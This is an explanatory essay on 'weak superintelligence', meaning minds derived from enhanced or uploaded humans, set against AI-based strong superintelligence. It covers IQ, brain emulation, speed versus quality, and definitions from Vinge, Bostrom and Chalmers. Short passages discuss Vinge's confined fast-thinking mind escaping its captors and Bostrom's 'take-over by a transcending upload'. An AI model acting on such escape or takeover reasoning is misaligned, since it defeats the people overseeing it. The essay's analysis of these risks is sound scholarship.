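# Weak superintelligence from enhanced or uploaded human minds: what it means and whether it could be reached gradually

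## Human intelligence and the ways proposed to exceed it

Weak superintelligence means minds that surpass the best human minds but originate from them. Such a mind could be a human mind running much faster than a brain can, or an enhanced brain or digital copy of a brain. Writers contrast both with strong superintelligence, which would differ from human minds in kind or have another design. Most writing on superintelligence now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where engineers train software without copying a particular brain. The human route starts from something that already works, but it is an open question how far it could be improved and whether small steps would be enough.

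### What superintelligence means

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the usual definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". That covers social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. A superintelligence would therefore have to beat leading physicists at physics and gifted diplomats at diplomacy. A chess program doesn't qualify because it can only play chess. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no individual could, they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

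Bostrom doesn't specify how much smarter than the best humans a superintelligence must be. This matters more for human enhancement than for AI. Someone slightly more able than anyone who has ever lived would be remarkable but not a superintelligence, so anyone who argues that upgrades can lead from one to the other has to show that they can close the gap, however large it is.

Bostrom defines superintelligence only by its performance, leaving open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. His examples are a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured cortical tissue, which is brain tissue grown in a laboratory. An enhanced human brain could therefore qualify on the same terms as a machine.

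### IQ and heritability

Psychologists measure differences in human intelligence with varied tasks, such as vocabulary questions, visual puzzles and memory tests. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others, though the link between any two is fairly loose. *Genetics and intelligence differences* (Plomin and Deary, 2014) cites an average correlation of about 0.3 across 322 studies, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Because the link appears across all kinds of tasks, statisticians can extract a single common factor, general intelligence or *g*, which accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores on a diverse battery of tests. An IQ score estimates *g*. It is fairly stable (the scores of people who took a test at 11 and again at 79 correlated at 0.63) and is among the better predictors of education and occupation.

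An IQ score expresses a person's place in a ranking. Test makers give the test to a large sample, set the average at 100 and scale the results so that one standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. IQ scores roughly follow a normal curve, so about 68% of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115, and scores further from the average quickly become rarer.

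| IQ | SDs above the average | People at or above this score, on a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |

An IQ of 200 thus corresponds to the top scorer among some 76 billion people, about nine times the number now alive. No test maker has a sample that could calibrate such a score. Nor does it mean twice the intelligence of someone who scores 100. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the intelligence researcher Richard Haier (2014) contrasts IQ with inches and grams, which have a true zero, so 100 units are twice 50. IQ has no such zero, so a person who scores 130 is in the top 2% of the population but is not 30% smarter than the average person.

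Researchers disagree about whether equal gaps on the scale represent equal differences in ability. The psychologist Russell Warne, chief scientist of the test publisher Riot IQ, argues in *Measurement and IQ Score Properties* (2025) that they do, so the step from 80 to 90 equals the step from 110 to 120. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* argues that the scores at best rank people. Haier, like Warne, calls the scale "interval", but he denies that a rise from 100 to 103 is the same as a rise from 133 to 136, which in practice puts him closer to the second view. If he is right, we can infer rather little about a treatment's effect on the most able people from a ten-point gain in average people, and a forecast of "IQ 300" merely extrapolates from a curve that psychologists fitted to ordinary humans. Test makers also reset the average to 100 from time to time, so a gain that everyone shared would eventually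 disappear from the scores.

Speed is easier to measure than intelligence. Haier reports that the psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed measuring mental ability through response times in milliseconds. Because response times have a true zero, "ten times as fast" has a clear meaning, while "ten times as smart" does not.

Heritability, roughly as *Personality Genomics* (2025) defines it, is the extent to which differences between people in a population are associated with genetic differences between them. For intelligence, Plomin and Deary put it at about 20% in infancy, 40% in adolescence and 60% in adulthood, mostly from studies that compare identical with fraternal twins. DNA-based studies give lower estimates. Common genetic variants account for about 20% of the differences among adults, according to *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*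 (2026), and the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, considers the twin estimates almost certainly inflated. The genetic share is also spread across many variants with very small effects. In one study of nearly 18,000 children, the largest effect of any single variant was 0.2% of the variation in scores. Heritability describes a population, so a figure of 60% does not mean that genes supply 60% of anyone's intelligence. It also does not measure how far a trait would shift if the environment changed, as *Genetics and Learning* points out.

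### Neurons, connectomes and emulation

Human intelligence depends on neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another across junctions called synapses. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, gives a figure of about 86 billion neurons for the human brain in *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026). Bostrom assumed about 5,000 synapses per neuron, which would make about 400 trillion in all. The brain learns and remembers because activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others, according to what are called its update rules.

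A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that biologists have complete connectomes only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre. A connectome also does not fully describe how a brain works. Nearly all of these maps come from electron microscopes, which show which neurons touch but reveal little about the chemical messengers and receptors that determine the strength of each connection.

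The most radical proposal for exceeding human intelligence is to use such a map to move a mind onto a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. People often call a model of a particular person an upload.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the inner process that makes the system do it. They give a formal version. Take a system whose state *x* changes at each step by a rule *f*, which depends on the inputs *I*, and which produces an output *O* by a rule *g*:

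x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the inner workings match, rather than through a clever choice of *G*.

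Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which allows the emulation to diverge as long as it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary is too thin a record to reproduce the diarist's mind, because many different brains could have produced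 the same pages. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

Copying a brain in this way would not require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a database of all the necessary low-level facts, together with the local update rules, would be enough, and that engineers might have both without knowing how the parts produce thought. But nobody yet knows which facts are necessary. Simulating neurons and synapses may be enough, or an emulation may also need to include the brain's other cells, its hormones, or even the states of individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question that only experiment can settle.

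### The proposed routes, and why they count as a risk

Researchers and futurists have proposed five main ways to improve on human minds. With genetic selection and editing, parents would choose embryos whose DNA predicts higher intelligence, or have doctors edit the embryos' DNA. Drugs would change brain chemistry to improve abilities such as attention or memory. Implants would link the brain directly to a computer through electrodes. Human–computer teams would leave the brain as it is and hand part of the thinking to software. Emulation would turn the mind into a program that its owners could speed up, copy and alter.

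Haier concluded in 2014 that there was no good evidence that any intervention, from memory training to early childhood education, raised general intelligence. This is partly because gains are hard to measure. People who take a similar test twice may improve through practice, and those who scored unusually low the first time tend to score closer to the average the second time, even without any intervention. Haier thought that genetics, drugs or brain stimulation might eventually succeed.

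The argument that success would be dangerous starts from the claim, made in the AI Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* entry (2024), that a superintelligence is probably too intelligent for humanity to control. Ordinary people stay in check partly because rivals, police and courts can usually work out what they are doing and stop them. Those checks would weaken against someone who could outthink everyone involved, whether that someone began as a computer program or as a human.

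*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a catalogue of events that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential, includes a case that starts from a human mind, "take-over by a transcending upload". An upload gains intelligence by running faster, using more hardware or streamlining its own design. Past some point it may be able to improve itself further, with each version designing a smarter one, a process that later sections call an intelligence explosion. It could then invent technologies that nobody else understands and stop other people from uploading. A successful upload keeps the original person's values, which is reassuring only if those values were good. Bostrom worries that the future could reflect the preferences of one egoistical individual.

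Some people draw the opposite lesson from human origins. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI systems with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values, and an upload would presumably be the most likely to have that advantage. The pace of enhancement also matters. In Bostrom's scenario, uploads arrive before human-level AI, and one mind improves so suddenly that it far surpasses everyone else, who remain at roughly the human level. If enhancement came slowly, and to many people at once, the first superintelligence would have near-equals who might be able to restrain it.

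## What "weak" and "strong" superintelligence mean

Two definitions of weak superintelligence are in use. The speed definition covers a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a biological brain. The origin definition covers a superintelligence that people develop from human minds by emulation, implants, genetics or drugs. An upload on a very fast computer could fit both, so the two are easy to confuse. Many other minds would fit only one, and a claim that is plausible under one definition can be false under the other.

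### From fast thinking to human origins

The contrast goes back at least to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge was arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited data access to the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the captors, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. The prisoner would not need to be cleverer than the captors, because he would have so much more time. Vinge called this advantage in speed "weak superhumanity". He thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own.

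"Strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking. Vinge found it hard to say what else it would involve, but he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

The distinction between weak and strong superintelligence does not depend on where the mind came from. The prisoner in the thought experiment stands for a machine. Vinge discussed human routes separately, as "intelligence amplification", and did not call their products weak. In discussing strong superhumanity, he even imagined a human mind that keeps growing until it is everything the original person was, "but vastly more".

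By 1998 the phrase had become "weak superintelligence". Bostrom posted his draft entry *FAQ* (1998) that August to a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. *FAQ* defines weak superintelligence as the result of running "a human-like brain at an accelerated clock speed", perhaps by uploading a person. At a thousand times normal speed, the upload would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Strong superintelligence would be "not only faster than a human brain but also qualitatively superior". The entry's examples of possible superintelligences include a human brain with extra circuitry.

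"Qualitatively superior" is vague, but Bostrom's reply to a list member in September 1998 helps clarify it. He distinguished fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw processing power, from crystallised intelligence, which depends on knowledge and conceptual tools. A gifted child from ancient Rome, raised today, could learn to do what we do. But if we were moved to an age of superintelligences, no amount of education would make us their equals. Knowing more therefore doesn't by itself make a mind qualitatively superior. Bostrom also warned that the line between weak and strong superintelligence may not be clear-cut, partly because humans could in principle work through a superintelligence's computations step by step.

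*The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) keeps both definitions almost word for word and adds some detail about strong superintelligence. Some of the new abilities might come from larger or better-connected networks of neurons, while others might require reorganising the mind or adding new layers of cognition. One route to strong superintelligence is to upload a person, then accelerate and enhance the upload, which might produce "a radically upgraded version of one particular human mind". Bostrom, like Vinge, therefore did not use "weak" to mean "derived from humans".

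The definition based on origin appears in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI. According to its entry on superintelligence, one developed from humans is "sometimes termed a weak superintelligence", though the entry doesn't name anyone who uses the term that way. It lists emulation, brain–computer interfaces, genetic engineering and nootropics (drugs meant to improve thinking) as possible routes. A strong superintelligence is one whose design does not share the architecture of the human brain, and neither definition depends on speed.

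The two categories don't cover every case, because "weak" refers to a mind's origin and "strong" to its design. Engineers might build an AI that imitates the brain's general architecture without copying any particular person. It would be neither weak, since it did not develop from a human, nor strong, since it shares the brain's architecture.

### Why the definitions are not equivalent

Speed versus quality is one question and human versus non-human origin is another, which gives four kinds of mind:

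| | Human quality, but much faster | Better than human in kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Developed from a human mind** | An upload running 1,000 times faster than a brain. Weak on both definitions. | A genetically enhanced person, better in kind than anyone alive. Strong on the speed definition, weak on the origin definition. |
| **Not developed from a human mind** | A fast AI system of roughly human quality. Weak on the speed definition, strong on the origin definition. | An AI better than humans in kind. Strong on both definitions. |

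The definitions agree about the sped-up upload and the AI that is better in kind, but disagree about the other two cases, both of which have been taken seriously. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce expects humans, whom he calls "organic robots", to rewrite their own genetic code until they reach "full-spectrum superintelligence". These humans belong in the top right-hand cell, and a reader who took "weak" to mean "merely fast" would badly misjudge Pearce's forecast. The bottom left-hand cell holds the machine that worried Vinge, which escapes using only ideas within human reach.

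Mixing up the definitions can easily lead to mistakes. Uploads and enhanced people might share human values, which would make them fairly safe, but there is no reason to expect the same of an AI that is only fast. Similarly, a sped-up mind might never think of anything a patient human could not, but that doesn't follow for a person with a differently built brain. A writer who applies both claims to every weak superintelligence would conclude that enhanced humans are benign because of their human origin and also limited, even though the argument for limits assumes a mind that is only faster, which doesn't describe them.

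The definitions also differ in whether a mind must be superintelligent to qualify. The origin definition applies only to minds that already are, so a drug that made people slightly sharper would not produce weak superintelligence. The speed definition would include an upload of a mediocre physicist running a thousand times faster, even though the upload might not outdo the best physicists, let alone the best people in practically every field. Whether it would depends on how far speed can make up for talent.

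### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the weak/strong distinction with three forms of superintelligence. In an endnote, Bostrom credits Vinge with the term "weak superintelligence" for sped-up human minds, although Vinge's word was "superhumanity".

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster, so doubling someone's speed would not be enough. At 10,000 times normal speed, an emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis within half a day.

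A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This wording corrects a small flaw in the 1998 version, which required a strong superintelligence to be faster than a brain as well as better. Read literally, the 1998 version had no category for an enhanced person who thinks at normal speed.

Bostrom uses "vastly" to mean a gap at least as large as the one between humans and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He argues that neither computing power nor teamwork fully explains that gap, since elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. Much of the human advantage must therefore come from specific features of our brains. He also cites people with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but are normal in most other respects. This suggests that some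 talents need specialised circuitry, so there may be talents no human has because nobody has the circuits. If we gained new mental modules as useful as those behind complex language, he writes, "we would become superintelligent". We would then count as strong under the speed definition but weak under the origin definition.

The remaining form, collective superintelligence, is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If at least one person in every 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have at least 700,000 of them alive at once. Its inhabitants would still have ordinary human minds, so its superiority would come from their numbers. Counting such a planet as a superintelligence is hard to reconcile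 with Bostrom's 1998 definition, which excluded companies and the scientific community. The book partly resolves this by suggesting that a collective that becomes integrated enough may turn into a single mind, and so perhaps into a quality superintelligence.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, treats the forms of superintelligence as ways of being better rather than as kinds of thing, just as a baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Collective intelligence then looks more like a means of achieving the other improvements than a separate one, and perhaps a rather inefficient means. One commenter, working from four lists of significant advances, estimated that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Either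 way, MegaEarth's science would progress much less than a million times faster than ours.

Bostrom also argues that, given time, each form could develop the technology to create the others. Yorick Wilks (2019) finds this conclusion odd for intelligence that is merely sped up. But if Bostrom is right, the differences between the forms matter most early on, because a sped-up mind could eventually build a better one.

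### How far beyond human

*Superintelligence* applies the word "weak" to enhanced humans. Bostrom concludes that biological enhancement is probably sufficient for "at least weak forms of superintelligence", and in his summary of the chapter he writes "relatively weak forms". He uses "weak" to describe degree, not human origin as in the LessWrong entry. "At least" and "relatively" imply a scale, and he goes on to contrast the potential of organic intelligence with the vastly greater potential of machines. His summary also describes emulation as a possible route to superintelligence without any such qualifier, even though an emulation has a human origin too. He can't mean speed either, because choosing embryos would not make anyone think a thousand times faster.

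Bostrom uses "strong superintelligence" similarly. He defines a human baseline as the abilities of a representative adult with present-day tools, and a civilisation baseline as the combined abilities of all humanity. Strong superintelligence is far above the civilisation baseline. In an endnote, he considers what would follow if it arrived by a route other than AI or emulation. A mind of human origin could therefore be strong in Bostrom's 2014 sense.

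In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines three levels of artificial intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. This is probably a higher bar than Bostrom's, as a mouse is less capable than a chimpanzee or a dolphin. Human enhancement would have to close the gap between the upper two levels. A mind slightly more able than anyone who has ever lived would count as AI+ if it were artificial, but it would still be far below AI++.

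Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. He would still class an upload of an average person running a million times faster as AI, not AI+. A mind that meets the speed definition of weak superintelligence therefore cannot reach AI+ through speed alone.

Enhanced people raise a different difficulty, because in one sense nobody can exceed human intelligence while remaining human. Chalmers avoids this by fixing the baseline at current human standards. He also stipulates that a mind with non-biological parts, such as a brain implant, counts as artificial, so it could be AI+. He doesn't settle whether a person enhanced only through genetic changes would qualify, however intelligent they became. The table sorts the same four minds by these later terms.

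| Mind | Form, in Bostrom's book | Grade, in Chalmers's article |
|---|---|---|
| Upload of an ordinary person, 1,000 times faster | Speed | AI |
| Genetically enhanced person, better in kind | Quality | Unsettled, because wholly biological |
| Fast AI system of roughly human quality | Speed | AI |
| AI better than humans in kind | Quality | AI+ or AI++, depending on the distance |

### Hard cases

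Suppose someone runs a thousand copies of one upload, all at normal speed. In Bostrom's terms they would form a collective, whereas a single emulation spread over many processors may become a speed superintelligence. The copies would have to divide up their work, which suits some tasks better than others. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a person thinking ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom thinks early emulations would lack the standard formats needed to exchange memories, so the copies could not easily merge theirs either. Each copy would still be a human intellect, not a weak superintelligence on either definition. Together they might not even be a collective superintelligence. In Bostrom's view a 50% rise in the world's population would fall far short of one, although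 a thousand copies of the best person in a vital field could have an effect out of proportion to their number.

Someone three SD above the best scientist in one field but ordinary in everything else would be no more a superintelligence than a chess program is, even though such people would be extremely rare. If ability in the field followed a normal curve and the best scientist were five SD above average, this person would be one in about 1.6 quadrillion, and even MegaEarth would have only about four. Narrow ability can still be important. Chalmers shows that his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need general intelligence, only an ability, such as programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability. A prodigy at programming minds could therefore matter far more than one at geology.

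An upload that programmers have altered until little of the original design remains is hard to classify by origin. Under the origin definition, as LessWrong states it, the mind is weak because it developed from a human, but also strong because it no longer has the architecture of a human brain. The speed definition avoids this problem because it depends only on what the mind can do. Bostrom says that a fundamental reorganisation of an emulation takes us "off the emulation path and into AI territory". This seems the better view, since if human ancestry were enough to make a mind weak, it would stay weak however much it was rewritten. A mind has to keep a human design to count as weak, but what it is made of matters much less. *The Transhumanist FAQ* describes a gradual form of uploading in which an implant or a simulation replaces each neuron in turn. If the replacements did the same job,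 the mind would still have a human design at the end. Redesign is a matter of degree, so any sharp line between weak and strong would be arbitrary.

The most familiar case is a person with an AI that does most of the thinking. In 1993, Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Chalmers would count such a pair as artificial, and as AI+ if it were intelligent enough, because he allows a mind to extend into its tools. But the term AI+ doesn't specify whether the human or the AI supplies the intelligence. One practical check is whether the system performs almost as well without the person. If it does, it is effectively an AI and belongs in the bottom row of the first table. If performance collapses, the human is doing something essential, and there is a better case for calling the pair an enhanced human.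 The check is inconclusive when both contribute a lot, and this is where arguments about human–AI teams begin.

### Which definition matters where

From here on, "weak superintelligence" means a superintelligence that people have developed from human minds and that still has a recognisably human design. This is the origin definition, and it applies unless the words "speed definition" accompany the term. A weak superintelligence in this sense can be better than human in kind, and "better in kind" will mean what "strong" means on the speed definition.

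Whether faster thinking can amount to better thinking concerns only the speed definition. Genes, drugs and implants fall under the origin definition, since none of them promises a thousandfold gain in speed. Emulation involves both definitions, because the owners of an upload could run it faster, change its design or do both. The argument for a gradual path and any forecast of when the human routes might succeed depend on the origin definition and on the distance between Chalmers's AI+ and AI++. Both definitions also matter for risk. Whether anyone could contain such a mind depends partly on how fast it thinks, as Vinge's prisoner shows, while any hope that it would keep human values depends on where it came from and how much it has changed since.

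## Whether faster thinking can amount to better thinking

Bostrom counts a human mind as superintelligent if it runs fast enough, while Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent. Their disagreement depends on how much extra thinking time helps, which varies by task.

### The arithmetic of speed

A year has about 8,766 hours. Dividing that by a fast mind's speed-up gives the number of hours that pass outside while the mind experiences one year.

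| Speed-up | Outside time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one outside day | How long an hour's wait feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 27 years | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 2,700 years | 114 years |

The middle row matches an estimate in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons, according to the supplement, fire about 100 times a second. Even if reproducing one firing took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The estimate is meant to illustrate what physics allows, and a faithful emulation of a brain might be much slower.

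In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines someone whose mind runs 10,000 times faster than normal watching a friend's teacup fall to the carpet over several hours. This somewhat overstates the time, since a cup takes just under half a second to fall a metre, which would feel like about 75 minutes.

Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than the captors. If a captor spends ten seconds typing a reply, the prisoner waits 116 days for it, long enough to plan for every possible answer. But the prisoner cannot make the captors read faster. At 200 words a minute, they would read only about 1,000 words in ten years of the prisoner's time. Speed would help the prisoner choose those words well, but escape would depend on what so few words could achieve.

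Vinge gave such a mind a few weeks before it burned out, but at a million times normal speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years, over ten times as long as people have had writing. Elsewhere in the same essay, he suggests that a mind that never grew in capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, which would take only a day or two at that speed. Both figures are guesses. Neither limit would protect the captors much, since the prisoner may need only a few years, but they matter for any project that requires one mind to stay inventive for millennia.

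### Work that waits on the world

Suppose that thought makes up a share *p* of a job and the rest is waiting for things to happen. If the mind speeds up by a factor *s*, the thinking takes *p/s* of the original time, while the waiting still takes 1 − *p*. The whole job therefore goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. In a ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one of waiting, *p* is 0.9. A thousandfold speed-up cuts the thinking to a little over three days but leaves the year of waiting, so the project goes only about ten times faster. Raising the speed-up to a million makes almost no further difference.

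| Share of the job that is thought | Overall gain at 1,000 times speed | Overall gain at 1,000,000 times speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 999 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Much scientific work involves waiting. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every experiment on them, and the remaining experiments run in real time. Building things also takes time, so even researchers who existed only as software would have to wait for better chips.

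Wilks similarly points out that a very fast mind could work out statistics about the names on each page of a telephone directory, but its owner's hands would turn the pages no faster than before. He suspects Bostrom of confusing a fast mind with a fast body, like that of the hero in H. G. Wells's story *The New Accelerator*, who takes a drug and walks among friends who seem to stand still. This is a little unfair to Bostrom. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, he accepts that the outside world would seem very slow to a fast mind, and suggests that it might partly cope by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world. But Wilks is right that the value of speed varies greatly between jobs. He notes that very fast trading programs have made fortunes, and doubts that a very fast teacher or diplomat would have much success. Speed helps a trading program because it can act within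 milliseconds, while a diplomat spends much of the day waiting for other people to decide.

The formula probably understates the gain in one respect, because it treats the amount of waiting as fixed. Someone with centuries to think between experiments could design each one to reveal more. If the ten-year project then needed only a tenth as much waiting, it would take about 40 days instead of a year. Mathematical research involves hardly any waiting. For example, Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent achievements a proof, which needed no laboratory, that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

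### The view from inside and from outside

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) imagines uploads in a virtual world running on an ever-faster computer. If the uploads and their surroundings speed up together, the uploads notice no change. If they could see the outside world, people there would appear to become "slower (but not dumber)". Outside observers would see the uploads speed up until they could no longer follow them, though for a while the observers could record events and replay them in slow motion. The uploads would make the same discoveries they would have made at the original speed, but sooner in outside time.

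If only the mind speeds up, it can reflect for longer on each thing it observes, which should improve its decisions, but new information arrives more slowly from its point of view. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. If only the surroundings speed up, as when slow colleagues suddenly start replying immediately, decisions become better informed but less carefully reasoned. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

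The answer depends largely on whether the task has a deadline. In a chess game with a few seconds for each move, a player who thinks a thousand times faster has the equivalent of an hour or more per move. That player's moves would be much better, and someone who saw only the moves could easily attribute them to greater talent. If both players had as long as they liked, the advantage would largely disappear. Bostrom's view therefore fits urgent tasks better, and Chalmers's fits tasks that can wait.

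With enough speed, one mind could also put in as many hours as a large organisation. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does. They require a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years, and to do so in a year or less. Ten thousand experts would put in 100,000 years of work in that decade, so a single mind would have to run 100,000 times faster than a person to match them within a year. It would also have to learn every specialism itself and stay productive for longer than Vinge thought likely.

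Hutter's slow-motion recordings could help distinguish a mind that is only faster from one that is better in kind. If people could follow the replay, the recorded mind was only faster. They might be unable to follow the replay at any speed if the mind was better in kind.

### The dog and the scrap paper

Vinge's example of a sped-up dog is the best-known reason to think that there could be minds no sped-up human could match. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) argues by analogy that just as no speed-up would give a dog a human intellect, there may be kinds of intelligence that no speed-up would give a human. Hutter similarly observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster. He sees no good reason to think that humans are near the top of the scale, though he can't rule it out.

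The dog analogy shows that speeding up some minds is useless, but it doesn't show that this is true of human minds. Unlike dogs, humans can write down their thoughts and follow written rules.

Bostrom himself raises a similar objection. A human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. If a Turing machine could reproduce everything that happens in a superintelligent brain, this human could do the same by hand.

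The objection depends on an assumption about physics. Bostrom appeals to Church's thesis, which he takes to cover everything that is physically computable. The usual form of the thesis covers only what a person could work out by following rules, so extending it to brains is a further step. Genewein and colleagues call a similar assumption widely accepted but not beyond dispute, since the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer could reproduce.

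Even if the assumption holds, the calculation would be impractically slow. Bostrom cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. A person doing one operation a second on paper would need between 3 million and 3 billion years to reproduce one second of ordinary human thought. Someone working a million times faster would still need between 3 and 3,000 years, and simulating a superintelligent brain would presumably take longer.

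Chess shows why extra speed often helps so little. A player could in principle find the best move by following every possible line to the end of the game, but Hutter notes that this is infeasible. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 30 times as much work. A player searching this way a million times faster would see only about four moves further, two for each side. Good players see further by ignoring most of the possibilities. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI. They argue that giving a crude search more computing power fails on nearly all realistic problems, and that breakthroughs come from narrowing the search. Thinking that is "better in kind" is plausibly thinking that is better at recognizing what to ignore.

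The person with the scrap paper also might not understand the result. They could copy out a superintelligence's proof one symbol at a time without seeing why it works or why anyone would want it. They would also need someone to give them the rules to follow, and whoever devised those rules would have done the difficult thinking. The scrap-paper argument shows that humans can in principle compute whatever a machine can, but not that they could do so in practice or understand what they had computed.

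### Are humans already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch believes that humans are "universal explainers", able to reach any explanation that any other mind could. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that human brains can run any program and are limited only by speed and memory, both of which people could augment with whatever technology a rival mind used. Deutsch would agree that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human abilities. A LessWrong discussion, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, quotes him as expecting AI to arrive through a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. If humans have already made that jump, a superintelligence could not make a further one.

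The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. As Deutsch describes his view, aliens might have brains adapted to ideas we could never grasp, however much hardware we added to our own. Deutsch replies that any specialised part of a brain is just a computer, connected to the rest by electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that produced the same signals could do the same job.

This reply is consistent with much of Bostrom's position. He argues for quality superintelligence on the grounds that human brains may lack useful circuits, and adding one would change the brain's design rather than its speed. Deutsch's device is therefore better evidence that people could upgrade a human mind than that a faster one would be enough. Deutsch could answer that an unmodified brain could run the missing circuit as a program, given enough time and memory, but the objections to the scrap-paper argument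 would apply again.

Memory is a problem for Deutsch in any case, because a mind that meets only the speed definition has the same memory as before, so it still has one of the two limits he recognizes. He also concedes that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that such limits amount to a difference in kind, because a finite memory restricts which theories a person can entertain. Writing things down helps, but a reader still has to hold enough of an idea in mind at once to understand it.

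Patel asks why, if everyone is a universal explainer, more than a fifth of American adults in one survey couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch attributes this to "software", meaning what people have learned and want to learn, except in cases of brain damage. Patel also cites identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that parents may respond to a trait the twins share that researchers have not measured. He also allows that software can be partly genetic, so evidence of heritability doesn't refute him. But this concession makes his claim less useful, because nobody knows how to rewrite inborn software.

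In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human cortex is unsuited to it, and compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, faster philosophers would mostly produce more work of the same quality. But progress would also be slow if the questions were badly posed or hard for any mind, so slow progress is not conclusive evidence that human brains lack circuits that philosophy needs.

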